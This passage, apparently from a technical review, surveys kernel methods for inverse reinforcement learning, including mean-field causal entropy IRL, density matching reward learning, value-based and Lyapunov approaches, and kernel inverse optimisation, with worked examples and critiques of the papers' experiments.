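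Bajgar and colleagues also tried both uses that Levine and colleagues had suggested for uncertainty. They measured the average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards, using a slower, more exact sampler to determine which rewards were plausible. Returns were scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. Planning for those worst cases raised QVIRL's score only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its average return over all plausible rewards from 106.4 to 89.6.

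Asking for demonstrations where they would be most informative worked better. On the grids, QVIRL's choices of where the expert should start next were nearly as useful as the sampler's, and in a simulated lunar landing task they were far better than random choices. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also uses GP uncertainty, but to learn a demonstrator's constraints rather than a reward. It learns them more efficiently than an earlier method by drawing random functions from the GP instead of using only the mean.

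## Maximum causal entropy with a kernel reward

GPIRL uses the soft Bellman equations to score a candidate reward. The same equations can be used to find the most random policy whose behaviour matches the expert's. If matching means having the same kernel embedding, solving this problem also yields a kernel reward. Anahtarci and colleagues develop this approach for large populations of interacting agents.

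### Causal entropy

The discounted causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E( −log π(a₀ | s₀) − γ log π(a₁ | s₁) − γ² log π(a₂ | s₂) − … ).

Each term measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is to someone who knows its current state. In the corridor, an agent that picks one of its three actions at random contributes log 3, or 1.10, at every step. With γ = 0.9, its causal entropy is 11.0. An expert who always walks to cell 3 and stays there has a causal entropy of zero.

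Ordinary maximum entropy IRL uses the entropy of whole trajectories. Gleave and Toyer show that this is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, which the agent doesn't choose. Suppose a driver always takes a road on which the journey lasts 15 or 25 minutes with equal probability. The trajectory has an entropy of log 2, although the driver's choice isn't random. Maximising trajectory entropy would therefore favour roads with unpredictable journey times. If transitions are deterministic, both kinds of entropy give the same model, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Causal entropy is also easier to maximise. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), maximising ordinary entropy is a nonconvex problem even in an MDP, whereas the causal version has a convex formulation.

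An infinite horizon creates a further difficulty because a trajectory's probability is a product with factors for every step. For the random agent in the corridor, each sequence of T actions has probability 3⁻ᵀ, which shrinks to zero as T grows, while the undiscounted entropy, T log 3, grows without limit. The probabilities of individual paths are then no longer useful. Anahtarci and colleagues' earlier paper, *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), avoids the product by optimising over policies directly. Discounting keeps the sum of the policies' entropies over all steps finite.

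### Mean-field games

A driver's best route depends on where everyone else is driving. Modelling every pair of drivers is impractical in a city, so a mean-field game replaces the other drivers with a distribution, ρ, which gives the share of the population in each state. Both the reward R(s, a, ρ) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, ρ) can depend on ρ.

A stationary mean-field equilibrium is a policy π and a distribution ρ such that π is optimal for an individual when the population's distribution is ρ, and ρ stays the same when everyone follows π. No driver can then gain by being the only one to change routes. In a large but finite population, the policy is approximately a Nash equilibrium.

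Traffic is a natural application for IRL because drivers weigh travel time, fuel, tolls, familiarity and risk in ways that are hard to ask about, but the resulting flow is easy to observe. If the demonstrations come from an equilibrium (πₑ, ρₑ), the learner can estimate ρₑ from how often drivers are in each state and hold it fixed, which reduces the inverse problem to one for a single driver in an ordinary MDP.

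Anahtarci and colleagues used a linear reward in their 2024 paper. Their kernel method allows nonlinear rewards but still assumes that every agent has the same reward function. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, using a deep model with a hidden variable to represent different objectives. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) is another extension, for populations whose agents cooperate instead of each pursuing its own reward.

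### The constrained problem

In the kernel method, the kernel compares triples (s, a, ρ). Let m(π) be the kernel embedding of a policy's discounted visits to state-action pairs, with ρ fixed at ρₑ. The learner maximises H(π) subject to two conditions:

1. The population stays at ρₑ when everyone follows π.
2. The embedding m(π) equals the expert's, m(πₑ).

If the drivers' true reward belongs to the RKHS, the second condition gives π the same value as the expert's policy under that reward. So π is optimal if the expert's policy is, and with the first condition, π and ρₑ form an equilibrium.

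Because the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, only the expert's own policy satisfies the second condition with that kernel, at least in the states that the population visits. Maximising entropy is then no longer needed to select among policies, and only determines how the policy depends on the reward.

The method requires finite sets of states and actions, and the learner must know the transition probabilities. Anahtarci and colleagues also assume that the learner knows ρₑ and m(πₑ) exactly. Estimates from trajectories approach these values as the data grow, but Anahtarci and colleagues leave for future work an analysis of how many trajectories the learner needs for a given accuracy.

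### From constraints to a likelihood

The Lagrangian method turns the constraints into prices. Anahtarci and colleagues first rewrite the first condition in an equivalent form, that the discounted visits to each state s equal ρₑ(s)/(1 − γ). They then introduce a number b(s) for each of these constraints and a function h in the RKHS for the embedding. Given these prices, the learner maximises the policy's entropy plus its discounted reward, where the reward is

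R(s, a) = b(s) + h(s, a, ρₑ).

The soft Bellman equations solve this problem, giving values V(s) and a policy π_θ, where θ stands for b and h together. To choose θ, the learner maximises the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, weighted by the expert's discounted visits dₑ(s, a):

J(θ) = Σ dₑ(s, a) log π_θ(a | s).

Since log π_θ(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), we can replace Q with the right-hand side of its soft Bellman equation. The value of each later state then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving

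J(θ) = Σ dₑ(s, a) R(s, a) − Σ ρₑ(s) V(s).

The first sum is the expert's return under the candidate reward. The second is the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy could achieve, starting from the population's distribution. The first is linear in θ, and the second is convex because it is the maximum of many linear functions. J is therefore concave, so any local optimum is global. J is also the negative of the Lagrangian's dual function.

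The gradient of J has two parts:

- for h, the expert's embedding minus the model's, m(πₑ) − m(π_θ);
- for b(s), the expert's discounted visits to s minus the model's.

When both are zero, π_θ satisfies the two constraints, and Anahtarci and colleagues prove that it solves the original problem. They omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from several formulas and reverse the gradient's sign in one remark, which matters to anyone implementing the method.

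The gradient for h is a difference of the same form as the reward in KPIRL. KPIRL replaces the old reward with each new difference, whereas here the learner adds a small multiple of the difference to the current reward. As the policies converge, the reward therefore settles instead of vanishing.

Each iteration has four steps.

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current reward and compute π_θ.
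2. Solve a system of linear equations, one for each state, to find the discounted visits of π_θ.
3. Subtract the model's visits and embedding from the expert's.
4. Multiply the differences by a step size and add them to b and h.

If h starts at zero, it remains a weighted sum of kernels centred on the state-action pairs, so it needs at most one weight per pair.

### Why smoothness needs a proof

Gradient ascent requires J to have a gradient. This is not obvious because no formula gives Q directly in terms of θ. Q is the solution of an equation in which it appears on both sides, and a change to the reward in one state affects the values of every state that leads there. Part of θ is also a function, so we need a Fréchet derivative, which extends the ordinary derivative to spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions.

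Anahtarci and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which the solution of an equation changes smoothly with its parameters. The theorem requires that a small change in Q affect the two sides of the equation differently. Discounting ensures this, because an error in the values of later states changes the current value by at most γ times as much.

The learner also needs to know how large a step is safe. A gradient that changes abruptly could send even a short step past the optimum. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that the gradient changes by at most L times the change in θ, where

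L = K²/(1 − γ)² × (1 + 2γ/(1 − γ))

and K is the largest norm of a state-action pair's combined features, one part for the state and one for the kernel. Steps of at most 1/L never lower J, and the gradient shrinks to zero.

This limit is conservative. For a Gaussian kernel, K² is at least 2, so L is at least 3,800 when γ = 0.9, and the theorem covers step sizes only up to about 0.00026. In their traffic experiment, Anahtarci and colleagues used 0.003, more than ten times that. The method still converged, though the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence at that step size.

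### The traffic experiment

In the experiment, drivers choose between a short main road and a longer alternative. The four states range from light to heavy congestion. Drivers in heavy traffic who take the main road stay in heavy traffic 50% of the time and reach light traffic 5% of the time. For the alternative, the figures are 25% and 15%. These probabilities shift slightly because light traffic becomes harder to reach as more of the population is in heavy traffic.

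Anahtarci and colleagues set the expert's policy by hand so that drivers mostly take the main road in light traffic and mostly avoid it in heavy traffic. They gave the learner expectations computed directly from this policy, so there was no sampling error.

The kernel reward had 12 parameters, four for the values b(s) and eight for the weights of a Gaussian kernel with length scale 0.5. The linear baseline had ten parameters, one for each state, one for each road and four for the population's distribution. Both ran for 10,000 iterations. The table shows the probability of taking the main road.

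| Congestion | Expert | Linear reward | Kernel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Light to medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Medium to heavy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Heavy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Anahtarci and colleagues report a policy error of 0.10% for the kernel and 11.60% for the baseline. They don't define the percentage, but their table clearly shows that the kernel policy is closer.

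A linear reward can reproduce the expert's policy exactly, although they conclude that it cannot fit any better than it did. This reward adds a term for the state to a term for the road, so it gives the main road the same advantage in every state, and they argue that this rules out a reversal of preference. But drivers in this model also care about where each road leads. With the published transition probabilities and a reward of 0, −4.01, −6.98 and −9.30 for the four congestion levels, plus 1.44 for using the main road, the soft Bellman equations give the expert's main-road probabilities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20. These drivers always like the main road, but in heavy traffic they more often take the alternative because it is more likely to get them out of congestion.

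The linear baseline could therefore have matched the expert, but it had not converged. Its gradient norm was still 0.037, compared with 0.001 for the kernel version. It had learned an advantage of 1.34 for the main road, already close to 1.44. Because J is concave, further iterations would probably have kept improving the fit. The experiment shows that the kernel version learned faster with the chosen step sizes, but not that the problem needs a nonlinear reward.

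It doesn't test generalisation either. The eight kernel centres are the eight possible state-action pairs, so the kernel reward can represent anything a lookup table can. Anahtarci and colleagues left terms for combinations of state and road out of the baseline because they would have made a perfect fit trivial, but the kernel reward has the same flexibility.

### Reading the learned reward

The policy depends on b(s) + h(s, a, ρₑ). Anahtarci and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in the RKHS, but b(s) is a separate number for each state that no kernel constrains. It comes from the constraint that keeps the population at ρₑ, so it need not reflect anything the drivers want. We also cannot ignore b and treat h as the true reward, because with a Gaussian kernel, any amount added to b(s) can be subtracted from h in the same state without changing the policy.

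Even the sum of b and h may not be the true reward, since several rewards can explain the same behaviour. The traffic example has a second exact solution, R(s, a) = log πₑ(a | s). Under this reward every soft value is zero, so drivers ignore which state comes next and simply prefer the alternative road in heavy traffic. If roadworks made congestion develop in the same way on both roads, drivers in heavy traffic would take the main road with probability 0.81 under the additive reward, but still 0.20 under the second. The kernel model can represent both rewards, and they have the same likelihood, so which one the learner finds depends on where gradient ascent starts and how it proceeds.

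Predicting the effect of a toll is harder still, because the toll would change the population's distribution. All the demonstrations, and all the kernel centres in the experiment, come from ρₑ. The reward at any other distribution is the kernel's extrapolation plus state terms that the learner fitted only for ρₑ.

### Populations that change over time

During rush hour, the distribution of traffic changes from minute to minute. Anahtarci and colleagues model this with a finite horizon and give each time step its own policy, population distribution and reward parameters. The policies must now match the expert's expectations at every step.

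With a finite horizon, the values can change at each time step, so the stationary algorithm, which looks for one set of values that solves the soft Bellman equations at all times, doesn't apply directly. Instead, the learner works backwards from the last step to find the values and policies, then forwards to find the distribution of states. The values are differentiable because each is an explicit function of those at the next step. The learner then minimizes the convex dual function by gradient descent. After n gradient steps of size η, the function is within ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/(2ηn) of its minimum, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ\* is the solution.

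Anahtarci and colleagues give another reason for the change, arguing that maximising the log-likelihood would match the expert's expectations only in total, not at each step. This would be correct if all time steps shared the same parameters. But here each step has its own, so the gradient has a separate component for each step, and all of them must be zero at the optimum. The cancellation that simplified J also works for a finite horizon, so the log-likelihood is again the negative of the dual function, and gradient ascent on the log-likelihood is the same as gradient descent on the dual.

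### Long-run average rewards

Alkır and colleagues, three of whom wrote the paper on discounted rewards, replace the discounted sum with the average reward per step over an infinite horizon. This suits a population in a steady state, where there may be no reason to value earlier rewards more than later ones.

Discounting makes the soft Bellman equations easy to solve because each application shrinks any error in the values by at least a factor of γ. Without discounting, an error can persist. The solution is also no longer unique, because adding a constant to every value leaves the policy unchanged.

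To fix this, Alkır and colleagues assume that each state s′ has some minimum probability ξ(s′) of coming next, whatever the current state, action and population, and that these minimums are not all zero. They subtract ξ(s′) from every transition probability. The remaining probabilities sum to κ = 1 − Σ ξ(s′), which is less than 1 and acts as the discount factor. The subtracted part is the same for every state and action, so it changes the values only by a constant and doesn't affect the policy. The corridor doesn't meet the condition because its moves are certain, so no cell can be reached in one step from every cell.

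Alkır and colleagues prove differentiability and smoothness much as before, with κ in place of γ. Their theorems assume the reward lies in the RKHS, and the researchers leave formal analysis of other rewards to future work. The cases of continuous states, finite samples and populations with mixed objectives also remain open.

In their kernel experiment, Alkır and colleagues model customers who use one of two providers, prefer one of them, and can stay or switch. At each step, a customer has a 20% chance of moving to a random state, so each of the four states has a probability of at least 0.05 and κ is 0.8. The true reward depends nonlinearly on the providers' market shares. Unlike in the traffic experiment, they computed the expert's policy from this reward. In equilibrium, customers switch only if they use provider 2 but prefer provider 1.

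After 80,000 iterations, with a step size within the proven limit, the largest error in any action's probability was 0.065. In a separate test with a linear reward, where agents decide when to repair malware damage, the largest error was 0.136. The expert never acts at random in either test, and because a soft policy gives every action some probability, no finite reward can reproduce the expert exactly. In the kernel experiment, the learner can therefore reduce the error only by making the differences in reward ever larger. The same would happen with real data if an action never appeared in the recorded trajectories, because the method does not penalize the size of the reward.

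Alkır and colleagues compare the learned policies and population distributions with the expert's. They know the true reward but don't compare the learned reward with it, and they don't test the learned reward in a market with different shares.

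## Methods that avoid repeated planning

KPIRL, GPIRL and the kernel version of maximum causal entropy IRL all solve a forward problem at every iteration, because they evaluate a candidate reward by the behaviour it would produce. This always requires a transition model or a simulator. It is practical on a grid of a thousand cells but can be impossible with continuous states.

*Density Matching Reward Learning* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2016) introduces kernel density matching reward learning (KDMRL), which learns a reward without solving the forward problem. The method estimates how often the expert is in each kind of situation and gives high rewards to the common ones. It needs no transition model and computes the reward with a single formula. A planner solves the forward problem only once, after learning, to choose actions using the learned reward.

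### The reward with the largest inner product

Choi and colleagues measure a policy by its average reward per step. If p(x) is the long-run share of time the expert spends at state-action pair x, the expert's average reward is the inner product ⟨p, R⟩ = Σ p(x)R(x). The learner replaces p with an estimate p̂ and looks for the reward R that maximises ⟨p̂, R⟩ subject to ‖R‖ ≤ 1. Without this constraint, scaling up R could increase the inner product indefinitely.

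KDMRL is the version with a kernel reward, R = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·), centred on a chosen set of inducing points. At each inducing point, the learner estimates the expert's density by placing a Gaussian bump on every demonstrated state-action pair and adding up the bumps' heights there. If z is the list of these estimates and K is the kernel matrix of the inducing points, the learner maximises

αᵀKz − (λ/2) αᵀKα − (β/2) αᵀα.

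The first term is the sum of density times reward over the inducing points. The second penalises the squared RKHS norm, and the third penalises the weights directly. The objective is quadratic, so its maximum is where the gradient is zero:

Kz − λKα − βα = 0, which gives α = (λK + βI)⁻¹Kz.

The solution printed in the paper instead has βK + λI inside the inverse, which swaps the two constants, and divides the result by the number of samples. The division is harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. The swap matters to anyone who copies the formula and tunes λ expecting it to control the RKHS norm.

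When β = 0 and K is invertible, the weights are α = z/λ, so the reward at the inducing points is Kz/λ. KPIRL's reward is K(dₑ − d̄), the expert's smoothed visits minus those of a mixture of other policies. KDMRL keeps only the expert's term. Dropping the other term avoids planning, but the reward no longer reflects which states the expert visits more than another policy would.

### When frequent states are not the rewarding ones

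Suppose the only reward in the corridor is in cell 5. The expert walks from cell 1 to cell 5, visiting each cell once, and the demonstration ends when it arrives. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, the density estimate peaks in cell 3 instead of cell 5, because cell 3 has visited neighbours on both sides and cell 5 has them on only one.

Choi and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. Their density estimate is meant to describe the expert's long-run behaviour, but a short demonstration also reflects where the expert happened to start. Statisticians who sample from a Markov chain often discard the early samples for this reason. Demonstrations are too short for that, so KDMRL gives the sample at time t in a trajectory of length T the weight

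cos( (π/2)(1 − 0.75ᵀ⁻ᵗ) ).

Their grid-world experiments use a decay of 0.75. Lee and colleagues used the same cosine to discount less proficient demonstrators, so KDMRL in effect treats the beginning of a trajectory as coming from a less proficient demonstrator.

The table shows the estimates for the walk. The only input is the cell number, and each row of densities or rewards is scaled so that its highest value is 1. The learned rewards use β = 0, the same kernel and one inducing point per cell.

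| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Density, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Learned reward, equal weights | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Weight on each sample | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Density, late samples weighted | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Learned reward, late samples weighted | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.72 |

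The extra weight on late samples moves the learned reward's peak only to cell 4. A policy planned on this reward would go to cell 4 and stop, one step short of the goal. It would earn no true reward, whereas the best policy from cell 1 earns 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561, so the expected value difference is as large as it can be. A large β smooths the reward again and moves its peak back to cell 3, even farther from the goal.

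A longer demonstration would fix this. If the expert stays in cell 5 after arriving, visits accumulate there and the learned reward eventually peaks at the goal. With β = 0, that takes 21 time steps in cell 5 when all samples count equally and 6 when late samples count more. Giving late samples more weight therefore reduces the time the expert must stay at the goal, but it doesn't correct the reward if the demonstration ends on arrival.

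The assumption that frequently visited states are rewarding is reasonable when the expert reaches a good state and stays there, or maintains some condition throughout, such as a safe distance from the car ahead. It fails when the expert spends most of the demonstration getting to a rewarding state. The reward-based likelihoods in GPIRL and maximum entropy IRL handle the walk better because they measure how probable a reward function makes the expert's actions, and a reward at the right-hand end makes four moves to the right probable.

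### What the sample-size theorem bounds

Choi and colleagues prove a result about how much data density matching needs. Let R̂ be the reward the learner finds from its estimate p̂, and let R̄ be the reward it would find if it knew the expert's true distribution p. Then

|⟨p, R̂⟩ − ⟨p, R̄⟩| ≤ 3 (R_max − R_min) D(p, p̂),

where R_max − R_min is the range of the rewards and D is the variational distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A second theorem bounds D in terms of the number of samples.

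The theorem compares R̂, the method's estimate from limited data, with R̄, its estimate from unlimited data. Neither is the reward the expert was pursuing, so the theorem would hold even if frequently visited states had nothing to do with reward.

In the corridor, for example, suppose the expert restarts in cell 1 each time it reaches cell 5. In the long run it spends a fifth of its time in each cell, so the reward of norm 1 with the largest inner product is 0.447 everywhere. As the data grow, R̂ approaches this constant reward and the bound falls to zero. But a constant reward makes every policy equally good, including one that never leaves cell 1.

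Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not address the expected value difference, because existing analyses of that quantity cover only rewards that are linear in their parameters. The theorem also applies to the version with the simple constraint ‖R‖ ≤ 1, whereas KDMRL uses inducing points and two penalties.

The second theorem's bound on the squared error contains terms of order 1/n and nd/N. The paper calls n the number of samples and N the number of bumps in the density estimate, but these labels are probably reversed, because otherwise collecting more samples would eventually make the bound worse. Even with the labels corrected, the second term never shrinks, because KDMRL puts one bump on every sample, which makes n and N equal. The theorem also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive states in a trajectory are not.

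### Grid worlds

The experiments are more encouraging. Choi and colleagues built each reward map from eight bumps placed at random on a grid, each with a height of +1 or −1 that faded smoothly with distance. The learner's features were those eight bumps in the linear version and 25 evenly spaced bumps in the nonlinear version, where the reward was no longer a weighted sum of the features. The researchers drew ten reward maps of each kind and five sets of demonstrations per map, on grids of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 cells.

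On nonlinear rewards, KDMRL had a lower expected value difference than every linear method on both grids. It did better than GPIRL with fewer than 200 samples and about as well with more. On linear rewards, it did about as well as GPIRL on the small grid. On the large grid, it did worse than maximum entropy IRL and maximum margin planning, two linear methods that use the transition model, but better than relative entropy IRL, which doesn't use the model.

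Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to the missing transition model and to a kernel that suits linear functions poorly. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. Learning took under 150 milliseconds on the large grid. This time grows linearly with the number of demonstrations and does not depend on the number of states.

The task probably explains part of why a method that ignores the dynamics could beat GPIRL with little data. The agents could stay in place, and roughly half of the eight peaks were positive, so an expert could often walk to a nearby positive peak and spend the rest of its 8 or 16 steps there. Density matching correctly infers rewards from this kind of behaviour. A grid with one distant goal would have been a harder test.

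### Driving

In the second experiment, people drove a simulated car on a straight three-lane road in three styles: safely at 36 km/h, fast at 72 km/h, and tailgating. Each style had 30 demonstrations, covering ten arrangements of other cars and three starting lanes. The features were the car's distance and angle from the centre of its lane, its speed, and the distance to the nearest car ahead in each lane. KDMRL used all the training inputs plus 1,000 random ones as inducing points. A controller that repeatedly planned a short way ahead then drove the car using the learned reward.

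The researchers tested each reward on the roads from the demonstrations and on a new five-lane track with five to ten moving cars. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision on the original roads and the average number of collisions in 60 seconds on the new track.

| | Original roads: safe | Fast | Tailgating | New track: safe | Fast | Tailgating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDMRL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
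| GPIRL | 23.3% | 20% | 78.3% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 20% | 40% | 12.5% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Relative entropy | 56.7% | 60% | 47.5% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

KDMRL also came closest to the human driving in its distribution of positions, gaps and steering. In most of GPIRL's tailgating collisions, the car hit the vehicle it was following.

These differences are large, but the comparison with GPIRL and maximum entropy is uneven. Both have to solve a forward problem over a finite set of states, so Choi and colleagues divided the road into 240 states, with only three positions along one axis, ten along the other and eight headings. The gap between two cars is hard to represent at that resolution, whereas KDMRL learned from the continuous data. The experiment therefore shows a practical advantage of not planning during learning, but it doesn't show that GPIRL's model of the expert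 is worse. On the grid worlds, which didn't need to be coarsened, GPIRL matched KDMRL once it had enough data.

The maximum entropy results on the new track are also odd. All five reported measurements, from average speed to the number of lane changes, are identical for the three styles to the last decimal place. Either the controller behaved the same whichever style it had learned, or there was a reporting error. Relative entropy IRL is the fairer comparison because, like KDMRL, it needs no transition model. KDMRL clearly beat it, but relative entropy IRL uses a linear reward, so KDMRL's kernel could account for much of the gap.

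Density matching suits driving because a driver who likes the centre of the lane spends most of the time there, and the demonstrations contain little travel through bad situations on the way to good ones.

### Learning reward and value together

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (Li and Burdick, 2017) starts from a problem where density matching would be unsafe, which is inferring the postures a patient with a spinal cord injury prefers from recordings of the patient's movements. Li and Burdick reject counting how often each posture occurs, because a patient may pass through an unwanted posture to reach a preferred one, or adopt it because a physician asked.

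Their solution keeps the Bellman equation but never has to solve it. The learner puts the kernel on the sum of a state's reward and its discounted future value,

f(s) = R(s) + γV\*(s),

where an agent collects R(s) on arriving in s. The value of an action is then the average of f over the states it might lead to, and everything else follows:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

V\*(s) = max Q\*(s, a)

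R(s) = f(s) − γV\*(s).

Any function f produces a reward and a value function that together satisfy the Bellman equation. The learner proposes f and computes both from it with a little arithmetic. Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL later used the same idea with Q-values.

Suppose again that the only reward in the corridor is 1 in cell 5. Then f is 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 in cells 1 to 5. For cell 4, the best next cell has f = 10, so the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For cell 5, it is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. A smooth kernel can represent f more easily than the reward, because f rises steadily along the corridor while the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at cell 5.

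The expert's walk is no longer a problem either, because its four moves to the right are likely if f increases from left to right. Even the crude guess f = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives rewards of −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5 and 0.5, so only cell 5 has a positive reward.

Li and Burdick fit f by maximising the probability of the expert's actions under Ramachandran and Amir's model of the expert. They represent f with either a neural network or a Gaussian process with inducing points. Like GPIRL, the Gaussian process version keeps only the mean. For a fixed kernel, the Q-values are linear in f, which makes the objective concave, so the learner can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The method still needs transition probabilities, but only for the states in the demonstrations.

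Avoiding repeated planning takes much less time. In a grid with 9,025 states, one gradient step took 12.4 seconds with the Gaussian process and 3.3 seconds with the neural network, compared with 20,942 seconds (nearly six hours) for maximum entropy IRL. The programs used different software, so the exact ratios mean little, but software differences alone don't explain a factor of more than a thousand.

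The evidence on accuracy is more limited. Li and Burdick compared the methods on object worlds of only 5 by 5 cells with two objects, measuring the correlation between the learned and true rewards. They conclude that their method is more accurate than the alternatives, but its accuracy did not rise steadily with more data, which they attribute to overfitting by the neural network. They left the Gaussian process out of the clinical test, which had 80,000 states and six patients, because it depends heavily on the inducing points and they know of no general rule for choosing them. In that test, the neural network's rewards suggested that electrical stimulation changed how well patients followed instructions, improving it in some directions and worsening it in others.

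Putting the kernel on f also changes what the features have to contain, because two cells with the same features get the same f. A reward may depend only on what is in the cell, but f includes the future, so it also depends on how far away the goal is. A feature that records only the colour of a cell could be enough to describe the reward but useless for describing f.

Small errors also matter more, because the reward is a difference between two large numbers. If the estimate for cell 4 is 9.1 instead of 9, an error of about 1%, the reward there becomes 0.1, a tenth of the true reward in cell 5.

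### Value functions with a stability guarantee

Control engineers often care more about whether a robot will reliably reach its target than about the reward. Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche build that requirement into the learning problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning: A Control Lyapunov Approach* (2021). They work with costs instead of rewards, and their learner estimates the value function V(x), the lowest total cost of getting from x to the target.

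A control Lyapunov function has its minimum at the target, and everywhere else some action can lower it. It is like the height of a bowl with the target at the bottom, so an agent that always moves downhill must end up at the target. The method relies on a known theorem that every such function is the optimal value function for some sensible cost function. This lets the learner search among control Lyapunov functions without first proposing a cost function.

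It also needs to know how an agent would behave under a candidate V. Finding the optimal behaviour would be a forward problem again, so Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche use a ready-made control law. If action u takes the system from x to F(x) + G(x)u, the law is

u = −c [∇V(F(x)) G(x)]ᵀ,

where ∇V is the slope of V and c is a positive constant. The agent looks at where it would drift without acting and pushes downhill from there. Take a point on a line that moves from x to x + u, with V(x) = x² and c = 0.25. The law gives u = −x/2, so the point halves its distance to the target at every step.

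Learning is then a regression problem with constraints. The learner chooses V from an RKHS to minimise the squared error between the expert's observed next states and those that the control law predicts, plus a penalty on the norm of V. From every state other than the target, V must fall on average at the next step. The learner cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of them and requires a drop large enough to ensure that V also falls between grid points. A version of the representer theorem then applies, so V is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the data and the grid points. This decrease in V is guaranteed everywhere except in a small neighbourhood of the target, whose size is determined by the grid spacing.

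In the first of two tests, the true value function was known. The function learned from 120 observations had contours of the right shape only where there were data. In the second test, a person steered a point to a goal while avoiding two costly regions. Four demonstrations, with 44 data points between them, were enough to learn a control law that reached the goal from anywhere in the test area by routes similar to the person's. Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche present both results as pictures, without an error measure or a comparison with another method.

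This method makes stronger assumptions than the others here. The learner must know the dynamics exactly, and the task must have a single target state, which rules out patrolling or driving with no fixed destination. A grid with ten points per dimension has only 100 points in two dimensions but a million in six. The method also outputs a value function that reproduces the expert's behaviour but is generally not optimal for the expert's own cost. Someone who wants a reward to reuse under different dynamics would still have to extract one.

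*Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tesfazgi, Sprandl and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the kernel with polynomials that are sums of squares, so V can never be negative. This gives a convex problem in continuous time and guarantees that the system reaches the target itself from any starting point. The paper also analyses how far the ready-made control law falls short of optimal.

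### Learning a decision-maker's objective

Inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field, asks what objective a decision-maker is minimising, given examples of situations and the decisions made in them. Long, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Kernel Inverse Optimization*, apply it to robot control. In situation s, the expert is supposed to choose the decision u that minimises

‖u‖² + 2h(s)·u

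subject to known linear constraints, such as limits on the force of a motor. The function h belongs to an RKHS. The full method also learns the quadratic part, but the experiments fix it as shown here. Fixing it excludes the zero objective, the counterpart of the zero reward.

For each example, the learner computes how much worse the expert's decision is than the best available one under the candidate objective. It minimises the average of these gaps plus a penalty on h. Each gap contains a small optimisation problem, but Long and colleagues use duality to merge these problems into one convex programme. In its solution, h has the familiar form of a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training situations. To act in a new situation, the agent minimises the learned objective for that moment, without planning future steps.

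Memory is the main obstacle because the programme grows with the square of the number of examples. With 20,000 examples, a standard solver needed up to 256 GB. Long and colleagues therefore update one block of variables at a time, mostly those furthest from satisfying the conditions for an optimum. They start from the solutions of smaller problems, each on part of the data. Within 20 rounds, the objective value was within about 0.0001 of the optimum on all six main tasks. The method also made 100,000 examples feasible, though still with up to 256 GB of memory.

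The experiments used simulated robots that hop, walk or run, with demonstrations from either an expert or a mediocre agent. The table shows normalised scores. The kernel and linear methods had 5,000 or 10,000 examples per task, while the two behavioural cloning scores come from earlier papers that used a million.

| Task | Kernel | Linear | Behavioural cloning | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
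| Hopper, expert | 109.9 | 31.8 | 111.5 / 109.0 | 108.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 50.2 | 20.6 | 30.0 / 29.0 | 47.2 |
| Walker, expert | 108.5 | 0.9 | 56.0 / 125.7 | 107.1 |
| Walker, medium | 74.6 | 0.0 | 11.4 / 6.6 | 68.1 |
| Halfcheetah, expert | 84.4 | −1.7 | 105.2 / 107.0 | 88.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 39.0 | −3.1 | 36.6 / 36.1 | 40.7 |

Without the kernel, the robot falls over instead of moving. A Gaussian kernel did better than a Laplace kernel on most tasks, but on the medium Halfcheetah data the Laplace kernel scored 52 and the Gaussian 32. The table gives the Gaussian kernel a score of 39 on the same data, and the only difference between the two results is which data Long and colleagues used to normalise the states.

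It is less clear that the method learns an objective in the sense that matters for IRL. Completing the square turns ‖u‖² + 2h(s)·u into ‖u + h(s)‖² − ‖h(s)‖², so the best decision is the allowed one closest to −h(s). Without constraints, the gap for each example would be the squared distance between the expert's decision and −h(s), and the method would be kernel ridge regression from situations to actions, which is a form of behavioural cloning. The constraints change this only when −h(s) falls outside the allowed range.

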